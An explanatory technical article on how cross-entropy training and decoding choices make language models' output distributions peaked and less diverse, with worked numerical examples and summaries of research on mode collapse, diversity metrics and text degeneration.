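# Peaked output distributions from cross-entropy training: overfitting, lost diversity and the proposed remedies

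## Cross-entropy, next-token distributions and output diversity

Cross-entropy is the loss function that developers minimise to train most language models, first on very large bodies of text and then, in fine-tuning, on examples of good answers. The loss is larger the lower the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next in the training text. Fine-tuned models often produce less varied answers than the models they started from, and researchers disagree about how much of this the loss itself causes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that cross-entropy lowers the probability of plausible alternatives along with bad ones, so a model fine-tuned on limited data gives less varied answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, attribute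 the problem to too little data. In their experiments, plain cross-entropy moves a model's variety towards that of the people it imitates as the data grow.

### How a model writes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, called the context, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens in Meta's Llama-3-8B). These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

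q(a | context) = exp(uₐ) / Σ_b exp(u_b)

Here uₐ is the logit of token a, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for". The logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for *all*, *the*, *your* and *that* become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

A decoding procedure then picks one token and appends it to the context, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. The probability of a whole response y = y₁, …, y_T to a prompt x is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

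q(y | x) = q(y₁ | x) × q(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × q(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

In the textbook's example, *the* has probability 0.77 after *all*, so the continuation *all the* has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

### What cross-entropy measures

At a single position, the cross-entropy loss is −log q(w), where w is the token that occurs in the data and q(w) is the probability the model gives it. The general formula multiplies minus the log of each token's probability by that token's target value, then sums over the vocabulary. The target is one-hot (1 for the observed token, 0 for every other), so only the observed token's term remains. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.82 when the model gives the observed token a probability of 0.44, 2.53 when it gives 0.08, and 0 when it gives 1.

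The loss for a sequence is the sum of the losses at each position, which equals −log q(y | x) because the logarithm turns the product above into a sum. Training code usually divides this sum by the number of tokens. It also feeds the model the true preceding tokens at every position, regardless of what the model would have written there. This is called teacher forcing.

Minimising this loss over a dataset is maximum likelihood estimation. The likelihood of the data is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to each example. Its negative logarithm is the summed cross-entropy, so the weights that minimise the loss also maximise the likelihood.

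The link to the distribution behind the data takes one more step. Suppose the responses come from some distribution p(y | x), for instance the answers that people would write. As the sample grows, the average loss approaches its expected value under p, and that value splits in two:

E_p[−log q(y | x)] = E_p[−log p(y | x)] + E_p[log (p(y | x) / q(y | x))]

The first term depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The second is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q), which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Minimising expected cross-entropy is therefore the same problem as minimising forward KL. The divergence is called "forward" because it averages over the data, whereas the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), averages over the model's outputs.

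If the true next-token distribution over four tokens is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, a model that matches it has an expected cross-entropy loss of 1.28. A model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of 1.39, and an overconfident one with 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 has a loss of 1.52. Cross-entropy measured against the full distribution therefore does not favour a peak that the data lack. But if the training set holds only one draw from this distribution, and that draw is the third token, the loss on that set keeps falling until the model puts all its probability on the third token, whose true share is 0.2. Much of the disagreement about what causes peaked outputs is about which of these two situations fine-tuning resembles.

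### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Pretraining is the first and by far the larger stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the openly released Olmo 3 models were trained on about 6 trillion tokens in their main pretraining mix. In that much text, similar contexts recur with many different continuations, so the sample provides a good deal of information about the spread of p.

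Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on prompt-response pairs to teach the model to follow instructions. Its datasets are far smaller than those used in pretraining. Li and colleagues made three passes over 61,135 pairs, while the reasoning version of Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples, all from two teacher models. Each prompt usually has one response, even when dozens would be acceptable. Li and colleagues think cross-entropy suits pretraining, where data are abundant, and classification, where each input has one right label, but not learning to answer open-ended prompts from a limited sample. Some fine-tuning datasets do show the range of responses to a prompt. Skobelev and colleagues used opinion surveys, in which many people answered the same question, and programming problems with many human solutions each.

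Most developers follow SFT with preference tuning or reinforcement learning, in which human or automatic judgements of the model's responses steer the training.

### Entropy, collisions and the effective number of choices

Li and colleagues use the distribution 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 as a worked example, and three numbers summarise how spread out it is.

Entropy is the average surprise, H(q) = −Σ q(a) log q(a). Here it is 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.28 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Four equally likely tokens would give 1.39 nats, the maximum for four tokens, and a single certain token would give zero.

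The collision probability, c(q) = Σ q(a)², is the chance that two independent draws from q give the same result. For a distribution with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30.

The effective number of choices is 1/c(q), which is 3.33 here. Four equally likely tokens would give exactly 4. The exponential of the entropy is a similar count, but it is higher here, at 3.60, because squaring the probabilities in c(q) gives the rare tokens less weight. A peaked distribution such as 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 has an entropy of 0.17 and only 1.06 effective choices.

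None of these numbers is too low or too high by itself. A model may put 0.97 on *Paris* after "The capital of France is" because it has learned the answer. Skobelev and colleagues therefore divide the model's collision probability by that of the target data. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as the data. They call any ratio above 1 mode collapse and any ratio below 1 over-dispersion. Other researchers use "mode collapse" for a loss of variety relative to the base model, the pretrained model before fine-tuning. A model can meet one definition and not the other, since a base model may itself be more or less varied than people are.

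Two long responses to the same prompt almost never match word for word, so Skobelev and colleagues replace the exact match with a similarity score between 0 and 1 and take the expected similarity of two independent responses.

### Decoding and temperature

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same context always yields the same text. Beam search approximates a search for the most probable whole sequence by keeping and extending several of the most probable partial sequences. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability.

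Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy decoding produces generic and often repetitive text, while plain sampling has the opposite problem. Each odd token in the tail has a tiny probability, but there are so many that together they appear often enough to spoil sentences. In an example from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture slides, plain sampling continues "The city of Paris is" with "accordion Tuesday gravel". Two common remedies cut off the tail. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and nucleus (top-p) sampling draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up a share p of the probability.

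Temperature, written τ, divides every logit before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. At τ = 0.5 the distribution 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 sharpens to 0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03, which has 2.54 effective choices. At τ = 2 it flattens to 0.33, 0.28, 0.23, 0.16, which has 3.78. As τ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Temperature is ordinarily applied only when a trained model generates text.

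### Measuring the variety of whole answers

Researchers usually sample several answers to one prompt and compare them. For example, ten answers might be four copies of answer A, three of B, two of C and one of D, where A, B, C and D are entirely unlike one another.

*Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) introduced Self-BLEU. BLEU scores the overlap of words and short phrases between a text and a reference. Self-BLEU scores each generated text against all the others and averages the results, so a higher value means less variety. In a comparison of six text generators, the one trained by plain maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimizing cross-entropy, had the lowest Self-BLEU. The other five were trained adversarially, against a second network or a related signal. All six produced less varied text than the training data.

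Embedding distance measures how much the answers differ in meaning. A separate network turns each answer into a vector, and the cosine distance between vectors is averaged over all pairs. The average is near 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and near 1 when they are unrelated. In the ten-answer case, 10 of the 45 pairs are identical and the average distance is 0.78.

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) converts the similarities between answers into an effective number of distinct answers. The method builds a table of the similarities between all n answers, divides it by the sum of its diagonal so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, and exponentiates the entropy of those eigenvalues. The score runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to n, when none resembles another (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026). For the ten answers, the eigenvalues are 0.4, 0.3,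 0.2 and 0.1 (the rest are zero), and the score is 3.60. When researchers compute the score and the average distance from the same embeddings, agreement between the two does not independently confirm either result.

The Distinct measure in *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100. Their program puts each new answer into the first existing group that the classifier judges equivalent, or opens a new group if there is none. Distinct is the number of groups, which is 4 in the example however unevenly the answers are spread among them.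 Small differences in Distinct are hard to trust because the classifier errs on about a fifth of pairs.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It applies where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code. It measures variety only indirectly, because a model that is nearly always right scores well even with no variety.

The choice of measure matters because wording can vary while meaning stays the same. Ten paraphrases of one idea have a low Self-BLEU but a Distinct score of 1. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's vocabulary grew more varied on open-ended tasks while the meanings of its answers converged. Zhang and colleagues found that BLEU and two other standard similarity scores diverged from human judgements of equivalence. A fall in Self-BLEU alone is therefore weak evidence that a remedy has given users more to choose from.

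### Why varied outputs matter

Users often want another suggestion after rejecting the first, for example when they ask for a holiday destination or a title, and a second suggestion that restates the first doesn't help them. Zhang and colleagues account for this in a utility score. They assume that the user asks for another answer with probability 0.8 after each one, and they give no credit to an answer equivalent to an earlier one. Standard tests usually don't measure this kind of diversity. Zhang and colleagues examined 67 benchmark papers from two conferences in 2024 and 2025, and over 90% of the papers judged a single or best answer per prompt.

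Variety also makes repeated attempts useful. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and a checker or scoring model picks one. Li and colleagues had a reward model choose among 32 responses to each question. Suppose the four probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 belong to four whole answers, and only the last is correct. Sixteen samples then include it 81% of the time, but sharpening the distribution to τ = 0.5 lowers this to 42%. If the first answer were the correct one, the same sharpening would raise the success rate of a single attempt from 40% to 53%, so whether sharpening helps depends on which answers the model already favors. Karouzos and colleagues compared two Olmo 3 variants that each solved about 49% of algebra problems at the first attempt. The variant with twice the diversity among its correct answers gained 15% from a majority vote over 16 samples, while the other gained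 7%.

Reinforcement learning depends even more on variety. It raises the probability of sampled responses that earn a high reward, and a response that is never sampled gets no reward. If a good solution has a probability of one in a thousand, 16 samples contain it less than 2% of the time. Li and colleagues base much of their case against cross-entropy on this point. They argue that SFT is seldom the last stage of training, and that a narrow distribution after SFT leaves the next stage with few distinct responses to learn from.

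## How cross-entropy moves probability onto the observed token

Li and colleagues begin their case against cross-entropy with its gradient, which gives the size and direction of one training example's push on every logit. Nobody disputes the gradient itself, but there is disagreement about the combined effect of many such pushes, which depends on how often the same or a similar context recurs with a different continuation.

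### The gradient on the logits

Let w be the observed token at some position. Putting the softmax formula into −log q(w) gives

L = −u_w + log Σ_b exp(u_b)

To find the effect of one logit uₐ, differentiate the two terms separately. The first contributes −1 if a is the observed token and 0 otherwise. The second contributes exp(uₐ) / Σ_b exp(u_b), which is the model's probability q(a). The gradient is therefore the model's probability minus the one-hot target t:

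∂L/∂uₐ = q(a) − t(a)

A gradient descent step on the logits raises the observed token's logit by the step size times (1 − q(w)). It lowers each other token's logit by the step size times that token's probability, so the changes sum to zero.

Suppose the model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the training text contains token 3. A step of size 1 multiplies each probability by *e* to the power of its logit change, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

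| Token | Probability before | Logit change | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.4 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 3 (observed) | 0.20 | +0.8 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The first step lowers the loss from 1.61 to 0.84 but hardly narrows the distribution. The effective number of choices only falls from 3.33 to 3.21, because the peak has mostly moved from token 1 to token 3. After ten steps on the same example, it is down to 1.17. These figures are only illustrative, because real training changes the network's weights and not the logits directly, but backpropagation starts from this vector of differences.

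The loss has no term that directly penalises tokens other than the observed one. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) shows this by rewriting cross-entropy as a reinforcement-learning reward. If the model samples the observed token, the reward is 1/q(w), which is 5 in the example, and for any other token it is zero. The other tokens lose probability only because the softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1.

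It follows that the alternatives must lose probability as a group, but a single one can gain. For a small step η, the probability of an unobserved token j changes by

η × q(j) × (c(q) − q(w) − q(j))

where c(q) is the collision probability. In the example c(q) is 0.30, so for token 4 the bracket is 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0, and a very small step would leave its probability unchanged. The bracket can also be positive. If the model has 0.97 on the first of four tokens and 0.01 on each of the others, and the second token occurs, one step of size 1 cuts the first to 0.89 and raises the second to 0.06. The two tokens that did not occur also rise, from 0.01 to about 0.02 each. Cross-entropy flattens a distribution that was confident in the wrong token.

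### Probability transfer and the complaints against it

Li and colleagues read the gradient as a set of transfers. They call the observed token the target and every other token a source, and each source hands the target an amount of logit equal to the source's own probability. For the example, the update splits into three flows:

(−0.4, −0.3, 0.8, −0.1) = 0.4 × (−1, 0, 1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, −1, 1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 0, 1, −1)

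(The published version misprints the first vector, with the 1 in the fourth place, which would make the flows add up to −0.4, −0.3, 0.4, 0.3.) The three sources lose 0.8 in total, and the target gains 0.8.

Their first complaint is that this transfer is "all-to-one", meaning that every source token loses logit, however suitable it would have been. In "I like coffee", the update for *coffee* also lowers the logit of *tea*, a good continuation that the model learned in pretraining. They argue that many such updates reduce variety and erode pretrained knowledge.

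A cross-entropy update lowers the logit of each unobserved token in proportion to that token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.3 loses 0.3 from its logit, while a nonsensical token with a probability of one in a million loses one millionth. The update therefore lowers the logits of the model's highest-rated alternatives the most, which shrinks the gap between them and the tail. In the example, token 1 starts out four times as likely as token 4. After one step it is three times as likely, and after ten steps 1.8 times. A one-hot target carries no information about which alternatives are better than others, so training on it does nothing to preserve their ranking.

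Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LP-SFT*, make this loss of ranking their main objection to cross-entropy. They examined the next-token distributions of two Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.1 model on chat, code and mathematics data, and found that many positions have a small set of nearly equally likely candidates. At some of these positions, several continuations make sense. At others, the context does not determine the answer, as with a digit in a random ID, where the model spreads its probability almost evenly over 0 to 9. In both cases, the unobserved candidates are about as good as the observed one, but training on a single observed token lowers their probabilities.

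The second complaint is that the transfer is unbounded. Li and colleagues describe cross-entropy as a loop that keeps moving logit to the target as long as any source token has a probability above zero, which is always the case under a softmax. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also call the flow "indiscriminate and unbounded". Li and colleagues would rather stop once the observed token is the most probable, which takes one step in the example. Greedy decoding would then produce the right token, and the alternatives would keep 57% of the probability. Li and colleagues developed their GEM loss from this idea.

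Both complaints rely on a simplified setting in which Li and colleagues fix one prompt, give it one label, and treat the prompt's logits as free parameters that no other example affects. The second complaint is provably true in that setting.

### Why a one-hot target has no finite optimum

Dividing the softmax through by exp(u_w) turns the loss into

L = log(1 + Σ_{b≠w} exp(u_b − u_w))

Every term in the sum is positive, so the loss is above zero for any finite logits. Widening all the gaps between the observed token's logit and the others by an amount g multiplies each term by exp(−g), so the loss always falls and approaches zero as g grows. A squared-error loss, by contrast, has its minimum at a finite value, where training can settle.

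The observed token's probability approaches 1 slowly because the gradient shrinks as the probability gets closer. In the four-token example, the loss is 0.08 after 10 steps, about 0.0075 after 100 and about 0.00075 after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in steps cuts the loss about tenfold and widens the logit gap by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this pattern holds much more generally. They studied linear classifiers, which compute each class's score as a weighted sum of the input's features. They assumed that the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weights gives every training example's correct class the highest score. For cross-entropy with a softmax, and for almost every such dataset, gradient descent with a small enough step size produces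 weights of the form

w_k(t) = ŵ_k log t + ρ_k(t)

Here k is the class, t is the number of steps and ρ_k(t) stays bounded. The fixed vectors ŵ_k are the smallest weights that score every example's correct class at least 1 higher than every other class. The weights therefore grow without limit, but only as log t, while the loss falls in proportion to 1/t. The starting point does not change this long-run behaviour.

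As a result, a model can become more accurate and more overconfident at once. Once the model classifies every training example correctly, further training mostly scales the scores up. If the final classifier misclassifies a held-out example, the loss on that example grows logarithmically with training time, because the model assigns more and more probability to a wrong class. Soudry and colleagues observed this in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass over the data), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the norm of the last weight layer doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. Validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but validation loss, which penalises confident mistakes, rose from 0.52 to 1.18.

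It is less clear how much of this applies to fine-tuning a language model. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent and covers linear models and a few restricted cases of deep networks, for example when training changes only one layer and the hidden units eventually stop switching on and off. Soudry and colleagues showed that Adam, the optimiser Li and colleagues used, also reaches zero training error, but the weights end up pointing in a different direction. The theorem also describes long-run behaviour, and Li and colleagues trained for three epochs, not 4,000. It does establish that cross-entropy alone supplies no stopping point when the model can fit one-hot targets. If training stops short of a spike, the reason is the number of steps, some added penalty, or the other examples in the data.

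### When the same context has several continuations

The effect of one example depends on the others because their gradients add up. Suppose a context occurs ten times in the training data, followed four times by token 1, three times by token 2, twice by token 3 and once by token 4, and the model already gives these tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Token 3's logit gets a push of +0.8 each of the two times token 3 occurs and −0.2 each of the other eight times, so the pushes sum to zero. The same is true for the other tokens. Averaged over the ten occurrences, the gradient on each logit is the model's probability minus the observed frequency, so it is zero when the two match.

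Here the transfer of probability stops when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, although Li and colleagues call it unbounded. If the model starts with a sharp peak, the gradient moves probability away from the peak until the same match is reached.

Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, develops the corresponding theory for next-token prediction. He argues that earlier work wrongly carried over results from image classification, where each input has one label. In text, different words can follow the same short context. In his example, "She is excellent at her role as a" might be followed by *doctor*, *lawyer*, *reviewer* or *mother*. He therefore groups the training data by context and records the relative frequency of each next token. The loss cannot fall below the average entropy of those frequencies, which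 is above zero whenever some context has more than one continuation.

He proves that, under gradient descent, the differences between the logits of tokens that did follow a context converge to the logarithms of the ratios of their frequencies. If *doctor* follows twice as often as *lawyer*, its logit ends up log 2, or 0.69, higher. Tokens that never followed the context have a target probability of zero, which a softmax cannot reach with finite weights. He also proves that the weights therefore keep growing, but that this growth only separates tokens the data contain in that context from tokens they do not. The one-hot case of Soudry and colleagues is the special case in which every context has exactly one continuation.

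The result assumes that the vectors representing the contexts stay fixed and that training changes only the final linear layer. It also assumes that the model can match every context's frequencies exactly, which Thrampoulidis guarantees by assuming that the vectors have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts. Large language models have a few thousand dimensions and vastly more contexts, so they don't meet this condition. Repeated contexts pull the model towards their observed frequencies even without these assumptions, because this follows from adding up the gradients.

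### When no context repeats exactly

In language-modelling data, short contexts often recur with different continuations, but long contexts usually have only one. Thrampoulidis's view that a dataset with a single continuation for every context is essentially improbable in language modelling therefore holds only for short contexts. With a vocabulary of 128,000 there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token contexts, some 350 times the number of tokens in Olmo 3's main pretraining mix. Real text uses only a small part of these combinations, so common phrases do recur, but a context of several hundred tokens almost never does unless one document copies another.

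In supervised fine-tuning, the context at every position includes the whole prompt. When each prompt appears once with one response, almost every context in the dataset is unique. In a unique context, the observed token has frequency 1 and every other token has frequency 0, so the lowest possible loss is zero. A model that could treat every context separately would put all its probability on the observed token, producing Li and colleagues' spikes. Opinion surveys are an exception because they contain many answers to each question.

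A language model does not treat contexts separately, however. It turns each context into a vector h and computes the logits from that vector with weights that all contexts share. If only these final weights change, a step on one context h changes the logits in another context h′ by

η × (t − q) × (h · h′)

where t and q are the target and the model's probabilities in the first context, and h · h′ is the inner product of the two vectors. If both vectors have length 1 and their inner product is 0.9, the second context receives 90% of the update. In the four-token example, its logits change by −0.36, −0.27, +0.72 and −0.09, although token 3 never followed it in the data.

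Now suppose that *doctor* follows the first context and *lawyer* follows the second, and that the model starts at 50% each. The step on the first context raises the probability of *doctor* there, and the step on the second undoes nine tenths of that gain. With small steps, the model therefore needs ten times as many passes to reach a given level of confidence as it would if it trained on either context alone. For a long time it gives roughly 50–50 in both contexts, which matches how often each word occurs across the pair. Eventually it learns to use the small difference between the two vectors, and both distributions sharpen towards one-hot.

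The outcome therefore depends on which contexts the model represents as similar, what followed them in the data, and how long training continues. If similar contexts have varied continuations, their updates partly cancel and the model spreads probability over several tokens. If they all have the same continuation, or a context has no similar ones, the updates all push toward the same token and produce a peak. A narrow dataset can produce peaks in this way even in contexts it doesn't contain. In a deep network, the context vectors also change during training, so the model can learn to represent two similar contexts more differently, which makes their updates oppose each other less.

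Skobelev and colleagues tested small language models in a setting where they could not rely on seeing the same context repeatedly. Their first synthetic language has 1,024 tokens, and the probabilities for the next token depend on the previous 16. That allows up to 1,024¹⁶ contexts, about 10⁴⁸, so any training set contains a negligible share of them. They trained models that could represent the language exactly on samples from it. As the samples grew, the spread of the models' predictions approached that of the language. Plain cross-entropy on one observed token at a time was enough to recover the spread because the models learned a rule that held across contexts. An artificial language whose rule the network can represent perfectly is a favourable case, and real prompts may have fewer similar contexts to learn from.

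Li and colleagues correctly describe how training on a single example transfers probability to the observed token, which harms good alternatives. Whether that harm accumulates depends on the rest of the data, so their argument requires fine-tuning sets to be too small and narrow for other examples to offset it.

### "Peaky" outputs in speech recognition

Speech researchers use the word "peaky" for a different phenomenon, which arises in models trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). Such a model labels each short frame of audio with a character or a special "blank". The transcript does not show when each character was spoken, so the loss is minus the log of the summed probability of all the alignments that give the transcript once repeats and blanks are removed (*Analyzing the Importance of Blank for CTC-Based Knowledge Distillation*, 2025). Trained models put blank almost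 everywhere and each character in a brief spike. *AdaMER-CTC* (2024) notes that researchers often interpret the spikes as overconfidence. *Why does CTC result in peaky behavior?* (Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney, 2021) traces them to how often blank appears in the possible alignments. With five frames and one character, 15 alignments fit, and blank fills 40 of their 75 frame slots. Starting from equal probabilities, gradient descent therefore raises blank first. This gives more weight to alignments with many blanks, which raises blank further. A model that ignored the audio ended up with a probability of 0.72 on blank. When Zeyer and colleagues divided each label's probability by its average over all frames, the spikes disappeared in their test case. The spikes do little harm to recognition but make timing unreliable. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) reports that, for one widely used model, a median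 of 67% of the frames inside a spoken word were blank. This explanation does not apply to language models, because the text fixes the token at every position, so next-token training has no blank and no sum over alignments.

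## How peaked token distributions become repeated outputs

Two sampled answers are identical only if they match at every token, and an answer has dozens or hundreds of tokens. A peaked distribution at one position is therefore not enough to make a model repeat whole answers. Repetition depends on how the peaks combine across the sequence and on how the decoding procedure treats less likely tokens.

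### From one token to a whole answer

If an answer consists of 20 independent choices between two options, and the favoured option has probability p in each, two samples agree at any one position with probability p² + (1 − p)², the collision probability of that position. They agree at all 20 positions with probability (p² + (1 − p)²)²⁰.

| Probability of the favoured option | Two samples agree at one position | Two samples agree at all 20 | Effective number of answers | Probability of the likeliest answer |
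|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.000001 | 1,048,576 | 0.000001 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.00002 | about 54,000 | 0.0008 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.019 | 53 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

If an output involves 20 independent token choices and the model gives its favoured option a probability of 0.7 each time, two samples will almost never be identical. At 0.99, they will be identical about two times in three. Longer outputs repeat less often at the same probability. With 200 choices at 0.99, two samples match only 1.8% of the time, about as rarely as with 20 choices at 0.9.

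Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this compounding. Their branching factor B is the exponential of the average entropy per token, so there are effectively B^N possible answers of N tokens. For a 20-token answer, halving B divides that number by 2²⁰, or about a million. In the Llama models they tested, B was two to five times lower after instruction tuning and preference training than in the base model, and at the first few positions it could drop from 12 to 1.2. B also tended to fall over the course of an answer, including in base models. When they replaced the start of the text with random tokens, B jumped and then declined again. They conclude that much of the decline comes from the model conditioning on its own growing text, separately from any effect of fine-tuning.

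The 20-choice calculation treats positions as independent, but in real text they depend on each other. Suppose an answer opens with one of two words, each with probability 0.5, and each opening determines the other 19 words. Only two answers are possible, but tallying each position separately would show a 50–50 split everywhere and suggest about a million.

The calculation also counts only exact matches. Suppose 19 of the 20 choices affect the wording and one decides which city the answer recommends. At p = 0.7, two samples match on every word about once in 54,000 pairs, but they match on the city 58% of the time. A sharp peak at the position that determines the content is enough to make answers repetitive. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to name a random city in the world, and the vast majority of the answers were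 "Valparaíso, Chile".

### What greedy decoding, beam search and sampling do with a peak

In the 20-choice example, greedy decoding always gives the answer made of the 20 favoured options, whether each has probability 0.51 or 0.99. Beam search finds the same answer, and if it returns a list of five, the other four each differ from the favoured answer in a single choice. Sampling picks each option with its assigned probability, so it is the only one of the three methods in which the sharpness of the peak determines how often answers repeat.

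Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, showed the difference between sampling and beam search by altering their training data. They replaced each occurrence of ten chosen words with one of two substitutes at a fixed rate, trained a new translation model and counted the substitutes in its output. Samples closely matched the rate in the data at every setting, but beam search produced the more common substitute too often and the rarer one too seldom. A model that has learned the right distribution can therefore still produce output with too little variety, because the decoder discards the spread.

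Changing the decoding settings has less effect when a model gives only a few tokens much probability. Yang and colleagues tested models on science and mathematics questions, first at a temperature of 0.6 with nucleus sampling at 0.9, then at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5% for the base version of Llama-3-70B, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for the fine-tuned version. They describe fine-tuned models as typically losing under 10% of their accuracy, but the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B lost a fifth, from 63.0% to 50.5%.

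### Too sure of single tokens, too spread out over sentences

Before chat models, researchers mostly complained that output distributions were too spread out. Ott and colleagues studied convolutional translation models trained with cross-entropy on up to 35.5 million sentence pairs. For English to French, 10,000 sampled translations of a sentence covered only 24.9% of the model's probability on average. Two human translations of the same sentence resembled each other more than two samples from the model did, with an average BLEU of 44.5 against 28.6 for English to French and 32.1 against 24.2 for English to German. In Skobelev and colleagues' later terminology, these models were over-dispersed.

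Yet beam search on the English–French model produced sentences in which only 20% of the tokens had a probability below 0.7. The two findings are compatible because the small probabilities the model gives to unsuitable tokens add up along a sentence. Suppose a text has 100 positions. At 95 of them only one word is suitable, and the model gives it 0.98. At the other five, people split evenly between two words, but the model gives one 0.95 and the other 0.03. At every position the remaining 0.02 is spread over many unsuitable tokens.

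Two people would then write the same text 3.1% of the time, while two samples from the model would match only 1.3% of the time, so the model's distribution over whole texts is too spread out. But only 13% of its samples contain no unsuitable token, and two of those match 74% of the time. The model has too little variety where there is a real choice and too much where there is not. An overall diversity score combines the two faults, so one can hide the other.

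When probability is spread over many sentences, the most probable output is also a poor guide to the rest. Suppose a translation involves 20 choices, and the best option at each has probability 0.8. The most likely good translation then has a probability of about 1.2%, so a faulty output that always takes the same form can beat it with a probability of only 2%. Ott and colleagues found this problem with copying. In their training data, 1.1% to 2.0% of the translations were largely copies of the source sentence. The trained model gave the first copied word a low probability, but after three copied tokens it continued the copy almost with certainty. A wide beam can keep the unlikely beginning until the continuation becomes near-certain. When they added 1% of artificial copies to clean data, a beam of 20 lost 3.3 BLEU points.

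How widely a model spreads probability over possible outputs depends on the task. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, found that grammar correction models concentrate probability on a few outputs, the most probable of which is usually good, while translation models spread it over many.

Narrowing the output distribution can even help when a model is too diffuse. *Mixed Cross Entropy Loss for Neural Machine Translation* (Li and Lu, 2021) splits the training target between the observed token and the model's own top choice. With this loss, five samples per sentence overlapped more than under plain cross-entropy (a pairwise BLEU of 25.99 against 17.52), but the quality of beam-search translations rose from 25.81 to 26.26 BLEU. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to every token,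 cut the overlap to 5.22 and raised quality to 26.48. Sample diversity therefore did not predict beam-search quality in this experiment.

### Repetition inside a single answer

A model can also repeat itself within one text. The standard early evidence comes from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019). They generated 5,000 texts with each decoding method, each time giving OpenAI's GPT-2 Large the opening of a web document and letting it write up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Perplexity in the table is the exponential of the model's own average loss per token on a text.

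| Source of the text | Share that ends in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

Greedy text had a perplexity of 1.50, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.67, compared with about 0.08 for human text. People regularly choose words to which a model assigns low probability. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is a permanent feature of language, since speakers avoid stating the obvious, and that better models trained word by word would not remove the gap.

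They also found that each time a phrase repeated, the model gave it a higher probability of repeating again. This held for most phrases they tried, including random ones. Once the repeated phrase is the top choice, greedy decoding cannot stop repeating it, whereas sampling has some chance of choosing a different token at every step.

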